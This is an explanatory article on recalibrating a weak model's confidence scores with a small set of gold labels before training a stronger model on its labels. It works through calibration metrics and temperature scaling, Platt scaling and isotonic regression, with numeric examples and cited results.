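# Recalibrating a weak supervisor's confidences on gold labels before training a stronger model

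## What is being corrected, and what would make a weak model's confidence accurate?

In weak-to-strong training, a less capable model (the weak supervisor) labels data, and a more capable model (the strong student) learns from those labels. Each label usually comes with a confidence, a number that should match the chance that the label is right. Recalibration uses a small set of examples with trusted labels (gold labels) to adjust these confidences before the student trains on them. Researchers study weak-to-strong training mainly as a stand-in for the AI safety problem of people having to supervise models that outperform them.

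Suppose a company wants a large model that can judge whether an answer to a customer's question is correct. It has a small model that does the job passably, 50,000 unlabeled question-and-answer pairs, and 500 pairs that experts have checked. The small model labels all 50,000 pairs and assigns a probability to each label, and the large model will train on the result. The small model gives half of its labels a confidence of about 0.97, but only 86% of those are right. The company would expect 750 wrong labels among those 25,000 but would get 3,500. The 500 gold labels are far too few to replace the weak ones, but they are enough to reveal a gap of that size and perhaps to correct it. Few experiments have directly tested whether the correction makes the large model any better.

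### The weak-to-strong setup

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the setup in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They finetuned a small pretrained language model, the weak supervisor, on gold labels and had it label examples it had not trained on. In the basic version, they then finetuned a much larger pretrained model, the student, on those weak labels alone. For 22 language benchmarks, they split each dataset in half, keeping examples that shared a question or premise in the same half, then trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other. For chess, they trained the supervisor on 50,000 puzzles and had it label another 50,000.

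To judge the outcome they also finetuned the large model on gold labels, which gives a ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) places the student between its supervisor and that ceiling:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor reaches 76% accuracy, the student 82% and the ceiling 91%, then PGR is 6/15, or 0.40. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR. The ratio is unstable when the supervisor and ceiling have similar accuracy. With a ceiling of 78% in the same example, one point of student accuracy changes PGR by 0.5. Computing the ceiling also requires gold labels for the student's whole training set, which the company does not have, so PGR is a measure for experiments in which researchers hide labels they already have.

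Published values vary widely. Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4, and roughly a tenth when the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. On a similar preference task, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, recovered 23% of the gap by tuning earlier methods by hand, while AI agents working on the same problem recovered 97%. However, one of the agents' best methods gave no gain beyond noise on a production-scale model. None of these experiments tested recalibration, but they show how much using weak labels better might help.

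### Soft labels, hard labels and where the number comes from

A supervisor that gives an answer a 0.83 chance of being correct can pass this on to the student as a hard label, "correct", with the number thrown away. Or it can pass on a soft label, 0.83 for "correct" and 0.17 for "incorrect". The usual training loss is cross-entropy. With $p$ for the supervisor's probability and $q$ for the student's, it is

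$$-\left[\,p \log q + (1-p)\log(1-q)\,\right]$$

and it is smallest when $q = p$. A soft label of 0.83 therefore pulls the student toward 0.83, and a hard label pulls it toward 1. If the supervisor's 0.83 ought to have been 0.70, the error goes straight into the soft target.

Burns and colleagues used soft labels for the language benchmarks and hard ones for chess, where the label was the move the supervisor rated most likely. The review *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (2026) reports that soft labels have outperformed hard ones in ordinary supervised learning on generalization, calibration and robustness. It also cautions that collected confidence values may be biased. Recalibration is meant to correct such bias.

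A weak model's confidence can come from several sources. In a classifier, a softmax function turns the raw outputs for each class (logits) into probabilities that sum to one. Burns and colleagues obtained their soft labels for the language benchmarks this way.

When the task is to choose between two answers, the supervisor is often a reward model, which gives each answer a score. Its confidence that the second answer is better is the sigmoid of the score difference, $\sigma(r_2 - r_1)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Scores of 0.4 and 1.2 give $\sigma(0.8)$, about 0.69. If the model had learned to give scores twice as large, the difference would be 1.6 and the confidence about 0.83, but it would still prefer the same answer. So a reward model can rank answers well and still produce confidences that are systematically too high.

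A model that generates text assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word), and the probability of the whole answer is the product. Long answers get small products regardless of their quality. The usual remedy is to average the log-probabilities over the $T$ tokens and exponentiate, which gives $p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$. For a four-token answer with token probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.7, the product is 0.48 and the length-normalized value is 0.83. Neither is the probability that the answer is correct. If a right answer can be phrased in five ways, its probability is split among all five, and the fourth root is a convenient adjustment for length that need not match how often such answers are correct.

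Finally, the model can state its confidence in words, as in "I am 80% sure". *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats these self-reports as often mis-scaled and therefore evaluates them by how well they rank answers. In instruction-tuned models, however, they are sometimes better calibrated than the raw token probabilities, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026). The same paper notes that one model can have accurate token probabilities and inaccurate stated confidence, or the reverse. A correction therefore applies only to one kind of score from one model, so a map fitted to token probabilities can't be used to correct stated confidences.

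### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its rate of success. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. Because few predictions share exactly the same confidence, one has to group them into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, bin by bin. A calibrated model lies on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean overconfidence. The plain diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a dramatic dip may concern a handful of examples.

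Expected calibration error (ECE) takes the bin sizes into account. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of predictions $|B_m|$ in each bin out of $n$ in all:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here is what the company might find on running its small model over the 500 gold examples:

| Confidence bin | Examples | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
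|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.7 | 100 | 0.62 | 58 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 150 | 0.81 | 105 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.033 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 250 | 0.97 | 215 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.055 |

The last column sums to an ECE of 0.096. Overall, the model is right on 378 of 500 examples (75.6%), and its average confidence is 85.2%.

ECE depends on the choice of bins and is biased on finite samples, and both weaknesses matter with a small gold set. For example, if a perfectly calibrated model with accuracy near 80% is tested on 500 examples split into ten bins of 50, chance alone will put each bin off by four or five percentage points on average. The measured ECE will then be about 0.045, when the true value is zero.

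Pooling the classes can also hide errors. Suppose "correct" labels at confidence 0.8 are right 70% of the time, "incorrect" labels at 0.8 are right 90% of the time, and the two are equally common. Together they are right 80% of the time, so the ECE is zero, but each soft label is off by 0.1. For soft labels, checking the probability of the positive class is safer than checking the confidence in whichever class the supervisor picked.

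Two other measures need no bins. Log loss, also called negative log-likelihood, is the average of $-\log$ of the probability the model gave to the true label. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, coded 1 or 0. Both are proper scoring rules, so reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. In the top bin of the table, replacing 0.97 with the observed 0.86 lowers log loss from 0.52 to 0.40 and the Brier score from 0.133 to 0.120. Log loss grows without limit as the probability of the true label approaches zero, so a few confident mistakes can dominate it.

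In the image and text classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested, ECE was typically between 4% and 10%, and it reached 16.5% for a deep network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Their explanation is that a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. In one run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while log loss on the test images got worse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that training language models to follow instructions and to please human raters tends to damage their calibration. Burns and colleagues, however, found their own weak labels "typically well-calibrated". A supervisor finetuned briefly on a classification task may need little correction, so the company has to measure its calibration before assuming it needs fixing.

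### Calibration is not discrimination

A supervisor can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidences don't help distinguish correct labels from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 75.6% of the time and reports 0.756 on every example is perfectly calibrated, but its confidences are the same for correct and wrong labels. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses a model of this kind, with a constant confidence of 0.6, to separate calibration from discrimination, the ability of a score to rank correct predictions above incorrect ones.

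The opposite case is a model that reports 0.99 whenever it is right and 0.90 whenever it is wrong. Its 0.90 confidences are badly inflated, since those predictions are never correct. But discarding every label below 0.95 would remove all the wrong labels and none of the correct ones.

The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Ties get half credit (*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, 2026), so giving every prediction the same confidence yields an AUROC of 0.5. The next table compares both toy models with the company's supervisor. For simplicity, it gives every example its bin's average confidence. The last row replaces each bin's confidence with its observed accuracy.

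| Confidence score | ECE | Log loss | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's supervisor, raw | 0.096 | 0.589 | 0.182 | 0.66 |
| Constant 0.756 | 0 | 0.556 | 0.184 | 0.50 |
| Perfect ranking, inflated numbers | 0.227 | 0.569 | 0.198 | 1.00 |
| Company's supervisor, corrected | 0 | 0.522 | 0.172 | 0.66 |

The model with perfect ranking has the worst ECE and Brier score of the four, although its confidences are by far the most informative. Log loss and the Brier score also rank the raw and constant supervisors differently. Both measures mix calibration with discrimination, and a lower Brier score can even go with worse calibration, according to *Probability calibration* in scikit-learn's documentation. Anyone reporting that recalibration "worked" should therefore give ECE and AUROC separately.

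The correction in the last row removes the calibration error without changing AUROC. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any rescaling that preserves the order leaves it unchanged. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) observes this of temperature scaling, a standard correction.

Discarding doubtful labels can also discard many correct ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Dropping low-confidence answers until the error rate fell to 5% also removed 52% of the correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in published work on factual questions, the loss was still about 28%. They studied models that decline to answer and did not train a student on the remaining answers, but the same arithmetic applies to dropping a weak model's labels.

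The distinction also bears on what a student inherits. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive a bound on how far the student's calibration error can depart from the supervisor's. For two classes it comes to

$$|\text{ECE}_{\text{student}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{supervisor}}| \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-d}},$$

where $d$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two models' probabilities differ. On this account a student that imitates a poorly calibrated supervisor closely ends up poorly calibrated too. That is plausible as a tendency, but the bound cannot hold for every pair of models. Let the classes be balanced and let the supervisor output 0.5 on everything, which is calibrated. Let the student output 0.51 on every positive example and 0.49 on every negative one. Then $d$ is about 0.0002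 and the bound caps the student's ECE at 0.014. But the student's 0.51s are positive every time, so its ECE is 0.49. The counterexample works because the student discriminates better than its supervisor, and in weak-to-strong training that is the hope.

### Where the correction enters, and which gold labels can fit it

With recalibration added, the company's procedure looks like this:

1. Train the weak supervisor on one set of gold labels.
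2. Run it on a different set of gold examples, the calibration set, and record each score next to the true label.
3. Fit a recalibration map, a function from raw score to corrected probability. Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression are the usual choices.
4. Run the supervisor on the weakly labeled pool and put every score through the map.
5. Use the corrected probabilities as soft labels, or turn them into hard labels with a decision threshold, or drop the examples that fall below a retention threshold.
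6. Train the strong student, and test it on gold examples that played no part in the earlier steps.

The supervisor's weights stay fixed from step 2 onward. The map takes only the raw score as input, so two examples with the same score get the same correction, however different they are.

Step 2 calls for different gold examples because a model's confidence on its own training data is a poor guide to its confidence elsewhere. In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) measured an image classifier's ECE as it trained on a fixed set of images. Early on, ECE was below 0.05 on both training and test images, even while the test error was above 20%. By the end, ECE had fallen to nearly zero on the training images but had risen close to the test error rate on the test images, because the network was just as confident on new images, where it was often wrong.

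Fitting a map to the supervisor's own training examples would reveal nothing to correct and might do harm. According to scikit-learn's documentation, the resulting map typically pushes probabilities closer to 0 and 1 than it should. The problem gets worse the more the supervisor has overfitted. Across the architectures that Carrell and colleagues tried, the difference between training and test ECE stayed below the difference between training and test error. If the company's supervisor scores 99% on its training examples and 76% on new ones, its ECE could differ by as much as 23 points between the two. If it scores 78% and 76%, reusing the training examples would do little harm.

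Existing weak-to-strong experiments have no obvious place for a calibration set. Burns and colleagues divided their language data between supervisor and student and kept a test set. Yao and colleagues split a dataset of preference pairs into three parts of 4,000, for finetuning on gold labels, weak labeling and testing. Wen and colleagues used one training split for the supervisor, another for the student, and held-out tests. A study of recalibration has to set aside additional gold labels, and to be fair it should compare the result with giving those labels to the supervisor as extra training data. The calibration set also has to resemble the pool the supervisor will label, because Guo and colleagues assume that the calibration set and the later data come from the same distribution, and gold labels collected from easy examples break that assumption.

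If the company has only the 500 gold labels for both training the supervisor and correcting it, it can use cross-validation. It splits them into five groups of 100, trains five supervisors on 400 examples each, and has each one score the 100 it did not train on. This yields 500 scores from models that had not seen the answers, enough to fit one map. The company then trains a final supervisor on all 500 examples and uses it to label the pool, correcting its scores with the map. This takes five extra finetuning runs of a small model and introduces a slight mismatch, because the map is fitted to supervisors trained on 400 examples but applied to one trained on 500.

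## How do temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression work?

Once the company has scores for 500 gold examples that the supervisor did not train on, it can fit a recalibration map. The usual methods differ mainly in flexibility. Temperature scaling has one adjustable number and Platt scaling has two, while isotonic regression can produce any curve that never falls as the score rises. A more flexible map can correct more kinds of error, but it also fits more of the noise in a small gold sample.

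Temperature and Platt scaling work on log-odds. If the supervisor gives the positive class (here, "this answer is correct") a probability $p$, the log-odds are

$$z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, a probability of 0.8 has log-odds of 1.386, and a probability of 0.2 has log-odds of −1.386. The sigmoid $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability. For a two-class model, the log-odds $z$ is the difference between the two raw outputs, so it is usually called a logit too.

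### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$:

$$q = \sigma(z/T)$$

A temperature above 1 moves every probability toward 0.5, and one below 1 moves it away. Suppose the supervisor gave a confidence of 0.95 to each example in a batch of gold examples and got 80% of them right. The logit of 0.95 is 2.944 and the logit of 0.80 is 1.386, so the temperature that turns 0.95 into 0.80 is 2.944/1.386, or about 2.12. The same temperature turns 0.99 into 0.90 and 0.70 into 0.60.

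A single temperature will rarely make confidence match accuracy at every score. Guo and colleagues choose the $T$ that minimizes log loss over the gold set. The best $T$ satisfies $\sum_i z_i(y_i - q_i) = 0$, where $z_i$ is the logit, $q_i$ is the confidence after scaling, and $y_i$ is 1 for a positive gold label and 0 for a negative one. The examples with the most extreme logits therefore have the most influence on $T$. The search is quick because the loss has only one parameter and is convex in $1/T$. Researchers already used temperatures in distillation, where they typically pick a value by hand to soften the teacher's outputs. Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use for calibration, where the gold labels determine the value.

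If each bin is represented by its average confidence, the best temperature for the company's supervisor is about 1.87. Scaling changes the average confidences from 0.62, 0.81 and 0.97 to 0.565, 0.684 and 0.865, compared with observed accuracies of 0.58, 0.70 and 0.86. ECE falls from 0.096 to 0.010. The second figure is optimistic because it is measured on the same gold labels used to fit $T$, but adjusting a single parameter clearly removes most of the error in all three bins.

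Temperature scaling suits the company's supervisor because its logits are too large by a roughly constant factor. It doesn't correct a bias toward one class. In the earlier example, "correct" labels at confidence 0.8 are right 70% of the time and "incorrect" ones 90%. Pooled, they are right 80% of the time, so the best temperature is exactly 1 and both errors remain. Temperature scaling also can't change hard labels taken at 0.5, because dividing a logit by a positive number never changes its sign. Using one temperature for a mixed pool can also leave parts of it miscalibrated, as Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) found for images with different kinds of corruption in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*.

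### Platt scaling

Platt scaling adds an intercept:

$$q = \sigma(az + b)$$

Temperature scaling is the special case of Platt scaling with $b = 0$ and $a = 1/T$. *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods* (Platt, 1999) introduced Platt scaling for support vector machines, classifiers whose raw scores are not probabilities. So $z$ can be any score, including a reward or an average log-probability.

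The intercept can fix the class bias that temperature scaling could not. The supervisor's positive-class probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 should be 0.7 and 0.1, which gives $a \approx 1.10$ and $b \approx -0.675$. A raw probability of 0.60 then becomes 0.44, and the hard label changes from "correct" to "incorrect". The same happens to every example with a raw probability between 0.50 and about 0.65, so using a threshold of 0.5 after the correction is equivalent to using a threshold of about 0.65 on the raw scores.

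The fit again minimizes log loss, now over $a$ and $b$, but Platt replaced the targets 1 and 0 with slightly softer ones. With $N_+$ positive and $N_-$ negative gold examples, they are

$$y_+ = \frac{N_+ + 1}{N_+ + 2}, \qquad y_- = \frac{1}{N_- + 2}$$

With 300 positives and 200 negatives, the targets are 0.997 and 0.005, which are close enough to 1 and 0 to make little difference. The effect is much larger with seven positives and three negatives, where the targets are 0.89 and 0.20. If every positive in a small gold set scores above every negative, targets of 1 and 0 would drive $a$ to infinity and turn the map into a jump from 0 to 1. The softer targets keep the slope finite. They follow from Bayes' rule with a uniform prior over the labels, according to *Probability Calibration Trees*.

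Lin, Lin and Weng proved in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines* that this fitting problem is convex, so a search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. They also found that Platt's published pseudocode calculated the loss incorrectly and might not converge. On one of their two datasets, it produced an average of 589 numerical overflows, while their replacement produced none. The solution is unique unless all the scores are identical. If a supervisor reports 90% confidence on every example, the map can only fit the overall share of positives.

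Platt scaling's sigmoid has exactly the right shape if scores follow a normal distribution within each class and the two distributions have the same variance, because the true log-odds are then a linear function of the score. *Beta calibration* reports that many classifiers violate the normality assumption, including naive Bayes, which treats every feature as independent evidence. It proposes a map with three parameters, $\log\frac{q}{1-q} = a\log p - b\log(1-p) + c$, which can adjust confidences near 0 differently from those near 1. When $a = b$, the map reduces to Platt scaling on log-odds.

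Platt scaling's results also depend on whether the sigmoid is fitted to probabilities or to log-odds. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, compared ten kinds of classifier and found that Platt scaling worked well for those whose predictions cluster in the middle of the scale, such as boosted trees, and poorly for naive Bayes, which pushes predictions toward 0 and 1. It slightly hurt neural networks that were already calibrated. But they fitted the sigmoid to outputs between 0 and 1. On that scale, a sigmoid cannot leave calibrated scores unchanged, because a curve that follows the diagonal near 0.5 reaches only 0.88 at an input of 1. On log-odds, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ leaves every score unchanged, and $a$ below 1 corrects predictions that are too extreme, like those of naive Bayes. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*,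 describe the log-odds version as the more natural one and note that scikit-learn applies the sigmoid to probabilities, so its users should convert their scores to log-odds first.

### Isotonic regression

In 2001, Zadrozny and Elkan, in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, corrected naive Bayes scores by counting. They sorted the examples by score, cut them into ten bins of equal size and gave each new example the share of positives in its bin. The bin boundaries were arbitrary, and nothing prevented a higher bin from getting a lower probability. The following year they used isotonic regression, which lets the data set the boundaries and forbids such reversals. It finds the function $m$ that minimizes

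$$\sum_i \left(y_i - m(s_i)\right)^2 \quad \text{subject to } m(s) \le m(t) \text{ whenever } s < t$$

The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm is the standard way to solve this. Suppose ten gold examples, in order of score, have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1.

1. Each example starts as its own block, with its outcome as the block's value.
2. The second example (1) stands above the third (0), which breaks the order. The algorithm merges them into a block with the average value, 0.5.
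3. The fifth (1) and sixth (0) break the order as well and merge into a block at 0.5.
4. The fourth example (1) now exceeds the block after it, so it joins them. The block of three has the value 2/3.
5. The last four examples are all 1, and no violations remain.

The next table compares this fit with the other two for one possible set of raw scores. Temperature scaling gives $T \approx 1.05$, and Platt scaling with the softened targets gives $a \approx b \approx 0.48$.

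| Raw probability | Outcome | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 0.27 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.73 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 0.82 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 0.88 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 0.98 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1 |

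Isotonic regression has no fixed number of parameters. It fitted four levels here, and with ten examples it could have fitted anywhere from one to five. It can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, including kinks and plateaus that no sigmoid can fit. But if examples scored at 0.9 were really less likely to be positive than examples scored at 0.7, it would give both the same probability instead of reversing their order.

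The ones and the zero in the last column are dangerous soft labels. With a target of exactly 1, the student's loss is $-\log q$, which keeps falling as $q$ approaches 1 and has no minimum at any finite logit, so training pushes the student toward ever more extreme outputs. Here, that target is based on only four gold examples. If 80% of answers with such scores were correct, four drawn at random would all be correct 41% of the time. If 40% of the company's pool also scored in that range, the map would label 20,000 examples as certainly correct, and 4,000 of them would be wrong.

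One remedy is to smooth each block by adding an imaginary positive and an imaginary negative, so that $k$ positives out of $n$ give $(k+1)/(n+2)$. The top block then gets 5/6 and the bottom one gets 1/3. Smoothing accounts for the amount of evidence, since a block of 100 positives out of 100 would get 0.99. It can also put blocks out of order. A block with 9 positives out of 10 falls to 0.83, and a single positive above it falls to 0.67, so the pooling has to run again. Clipping, a cruder remedy, limits all outputs to a range such as 0.02 to 0.98, which prevents infinite losses but gives a block of 4 positives out of 4 the same 0.98 as a block of 100 out of 100.

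Adding one example of each kind pulls estimates toward 0.5, which is a poor choice when one class is rare. Zadrozny and Elkan instead pulled them toward the overall share of positives, $\pi$, using $(k + \pi m)/(n + m)$, where the constant $m$ sets the strength of the pull. Their data came from a charity appeal to which about 5% of people responded. The raw estimates were the shares of donors in the small groups formed by a decision tree, and they ranged from 0 to 1. With $m = 200$, the smoothed estimates ranged from 0.02 to 0.10. The mean squared error on about 96,000 new people fell from 0.102 to 0.096, compared with 0.101 when the estimates were pulled toward 0.5.

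Venn–Abers prediction deals with the same problem by refitting. It adds the new example to the gold set twice, once with outcome 0 and once with outcome 1, and runs isotonic regression each time. For an example that scores above all ten in the table, the two fits give $p_0 = 0.8$ and $p_1 = 1$, which the formula $p_1/(1 - p_0 + p_1)$ combines into 0.83. For an example that scores below all ten, the result is 0.33. *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* (2015) presents the method as a response to reports that plain isotonic regression is often miscalibrated and overfits scarce data. It found the combined probabilities consistently more accurate than those of existing methods.

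Isotonic regression can also appear to improve discrimination. In the table, the raw scores have an AUROC of 0.81 for separating positives from negatives, and the isotonic values have 0.88. The gain comes from the merging, which turns pairs in the wrong order into ties, and AUROC counts a tie as half a correct pair. Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil (2007), in *PAV and the ROC Convex Hull*, showed that the algorithm is equivalent to replacing the ROC curve with the smallest convex outline above it. But the merging relies on the gold labels, so the gain may vanish on new data, where the ties can just as easily lower the AUROC.

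### How many gold labels each method needs

Counting successes in each bin separately is more flexible than temperature scaling but can be less precise. In a rough calculation with the company's 500 gold labels, the 95% interval for $1/T$ is about 0.44 to 0.63, so the corrected value of a raw 0.97 lies between 0.82 and 0.90. Counting successes among the 250 examples in that bin gives the same range. In the middle bin, temperature scaling corrects a raw 0.81 to between 0.65 and 0.71, while counting the 150 examples there gives a wider range of 0.63 to 0.77. Temperature scaling is more precise here because it also uses data from the other bins, but its central value of 0.684 is slightly off the observed 0.70.

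With 50 gold labels, even temperature scaling becomes imprecise, and the corrected value for a raw confidence of 0.97 could be anything from 0.69 to 0.95. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also notes that temperature scaling performs poorly with few labels. The paper's method uses no labels and instead adjusts an instruction-tuned model until its probabilities are compatible with those of its better-calibrated base model. On common multiple-choice benchmarks, this cut ECE by more than 40% for three families of language models with 8 billion parameters. A company with almost no gold labels could try this on its supervisor if the base model's probabilities are trustworthy.

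Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana varied the calibration set from 32 to 8,192 cases on eight two-class problems and measured the squared error after calibration. For all nine classifiers they plotted, Platt scaling beat isotonic regression until the set reached roughly 200 to 1,000 cases, depending on the classifier. From 1,000 cases on, isotonic regression was always at least as good. The company has 500 labels, a size at which the better method depends on the classifier. These experiments gave Platt scaling a less suitable input than log-odds, so with log-odds it might keep its lead at larger set sizes.

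In the same experiments, neither method helped much with neural networks, logistic regression and other models that were already well calibrated, even with thousands of cases, and both did harm when fitted on small sets. Guo and colleagues saw a mild version of this on a set of news articles, where temperature scaling raised ECE from an already low 0.85% to 0.91%. Burns and colleagues described their weak supervisors as typically well calibrated, so a correction fitted on 50 or 100 gold labels might well have made their soft labels worse.

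### Results on language models

In the largest recent comparison, which covers nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset, Berta and colleagues found that smooth calibration maps generally beat those that sort scores into bins. But the comparison used only tabular and image data and included no language models.

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, ran all three methods on language models of about the size that might serve as weak supervisors. Eleven instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge (school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and stated a confidence from 0 to 100. Each map used 200 gold questions per dataset. Shen chose the temperature that minimized ECE on them, where Guo and colleagues minimized log loss. In eight of the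 22 pairings of model and dataset, the search for a temperature ran to its upper limit of 100. Averaging the reported ECE values with and without those eight gives:

| Correction | All 22 pairings | 8 at the temperature limit | Other 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.343 | 0.552 | 0.224 |
| Temperature | 0.122 | 0.209 | 0.072 |
| Platt | 0.055 | 0.062 | 0.051 |
| Isotonic | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.050 |

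In those eight pairings, the models nearly always stated confidences above 0.5 but were right less than half the time. Temperature scaling can't move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it, so ECE can't fall below the difference between 0.5 and the accuracy. Gemma3-1B, for instance, was right on 25.5% of the science questions, so the lowest ECE it could reach was 0.245. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030. Temperature scaling has this limit because a stated confidence only divides the probability between "right" and "wrong". With access to the model's logits for the four answer options, it could have moved their probabilities toward 0.25 each.

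Elsewhere the differences are modest. Shen writes that Platt scaling and isotonic regression beat temperature scaling throughout, but the reported figures show a lower ECE for temperature scaling than for Platt scaling in six pairings. For the best-calibrated model, Qwen2.5-14B on the science questions, all three corrections made ECE slightly worse. Platt scaling and isotonic regression perform too similarly to say which is better. With 200 gold labels, even the estimate of a model's overall accuracy has a standard error of about three percentage points, and that error carries over into any map fitted on those labels.

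The low ECE values are also weak evidence that the corrected confidences would be useful. After Platt scaling, Gemma3-1B's confidences still had an AUROC of 0.516, close to the chance level of 0.5, so the scaling had mostly replaced inflated confidences with the model's average accuracy. No model in the study had an AUROC above 0.66. Isotonic regression also made the scores coarser, reducing an average of 20 distinct confidence levels to about five, and in the worst cases to one.

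*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports a similar flattening when language models annotate texts, a setting close to that of a weak supervisor. With 1,000 gold labels for each of nine datasets, Platt scaling and beta calibration often cut calibration error from above 0.40 to below 0.03, but the corrected scores nearly collapsed onto a single value. The paper favors temperature scaling because it preserves the model's ability to discriminate, but Platt scaling with a positive slope also preserves the order of the scores. With $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.8$, raw confidences from 0.60 to 0.99 all land between 0.69 and 0.74, in their original order. Accurate probabilities should fall in such a narrow range if the raw score is only weakly related to whether a label is right.

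*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that 50 gold examples were enough to reduce ECE substantially for generated answers to mathematics questions, and that isotonic regression often reduced it most. This is compatible with Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana's older learning curves, which compare two corrections with each other, because the mathematics study shows that either correction is better than leaving badly inflated scores alone. ECE may also favor isotonic regression slightly, because a map with only a few output values fills only a few bins, so random variation adds less to the total.

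### Many classes

With $K$ classes, temperature scaling divides all $K$ logits by the same $T$ before the softmax:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Temperature scaling doesn't change which class is most likely, so it doesn't affect accuracy. It can change the order of confidences across examples, but only when there are more than two classes. Suppose one example has logits 1, 0 and −10, and another has 2, 0 and 0. At $T = 1$, their top confidences are 0.73 and 0.79. At $T = 2$, they are 0.62 and 0.58. The second example's confidence falls more because two other classes have non-negligible probability, compared with one in the first example. AUROC can therefore rise or fall slightly.

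Guo and colleagues extended Platt scaling in two ways. Vector scaling gives each class its own slope and intercept, for a total of $2K$ parameters. Matrix scaling lets every logit influence every class and has $K^2 + K$ parameters. For the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters, which they fitted on 5,000 images. For one deep network, it raised ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%, while temperature scaling lowered it to 1.3%. Vector scaling did as well as temperature scaling, but only because its fitted factors were nearly the same for every class.

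To use isotonic regression with more than two classes, one usually fits a separate map for each class against all the others, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If three maps return 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, the final probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Rescaling disturbs the calibration of each map, and it fails if all of them return 0. The predicted class may also change. Each map may also have few positive examples to fit, and each CIFAR-100 class had only about 50 in the calibration set. On the same network, isotonic regression reached an ECE of 5.0%. It was competitive with two classes, reaching an ECE of 1.65% on movie reviews labeled positive or negative, against 1.84% for temperature scaling. Berta and colleagues likewise conclude that problems with many classes require methods designed for them.

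### Preference pairs and generated answers

When a reward model compares two answers, temperature scaling gives the probability that the second is better as $\sigma((r_2 - r_1)/T)$. Adding an intercept $b$ would make little sense because the order of the answers is arbitrary. If $b$ were nonzero, the two answers' probabilities of being better, each computed with that answer in second place, would not sum to 1. Temperature scaling's inability to change hard labels is therefore appropriate for a preference supervisor, unless the model favors answers by their position.

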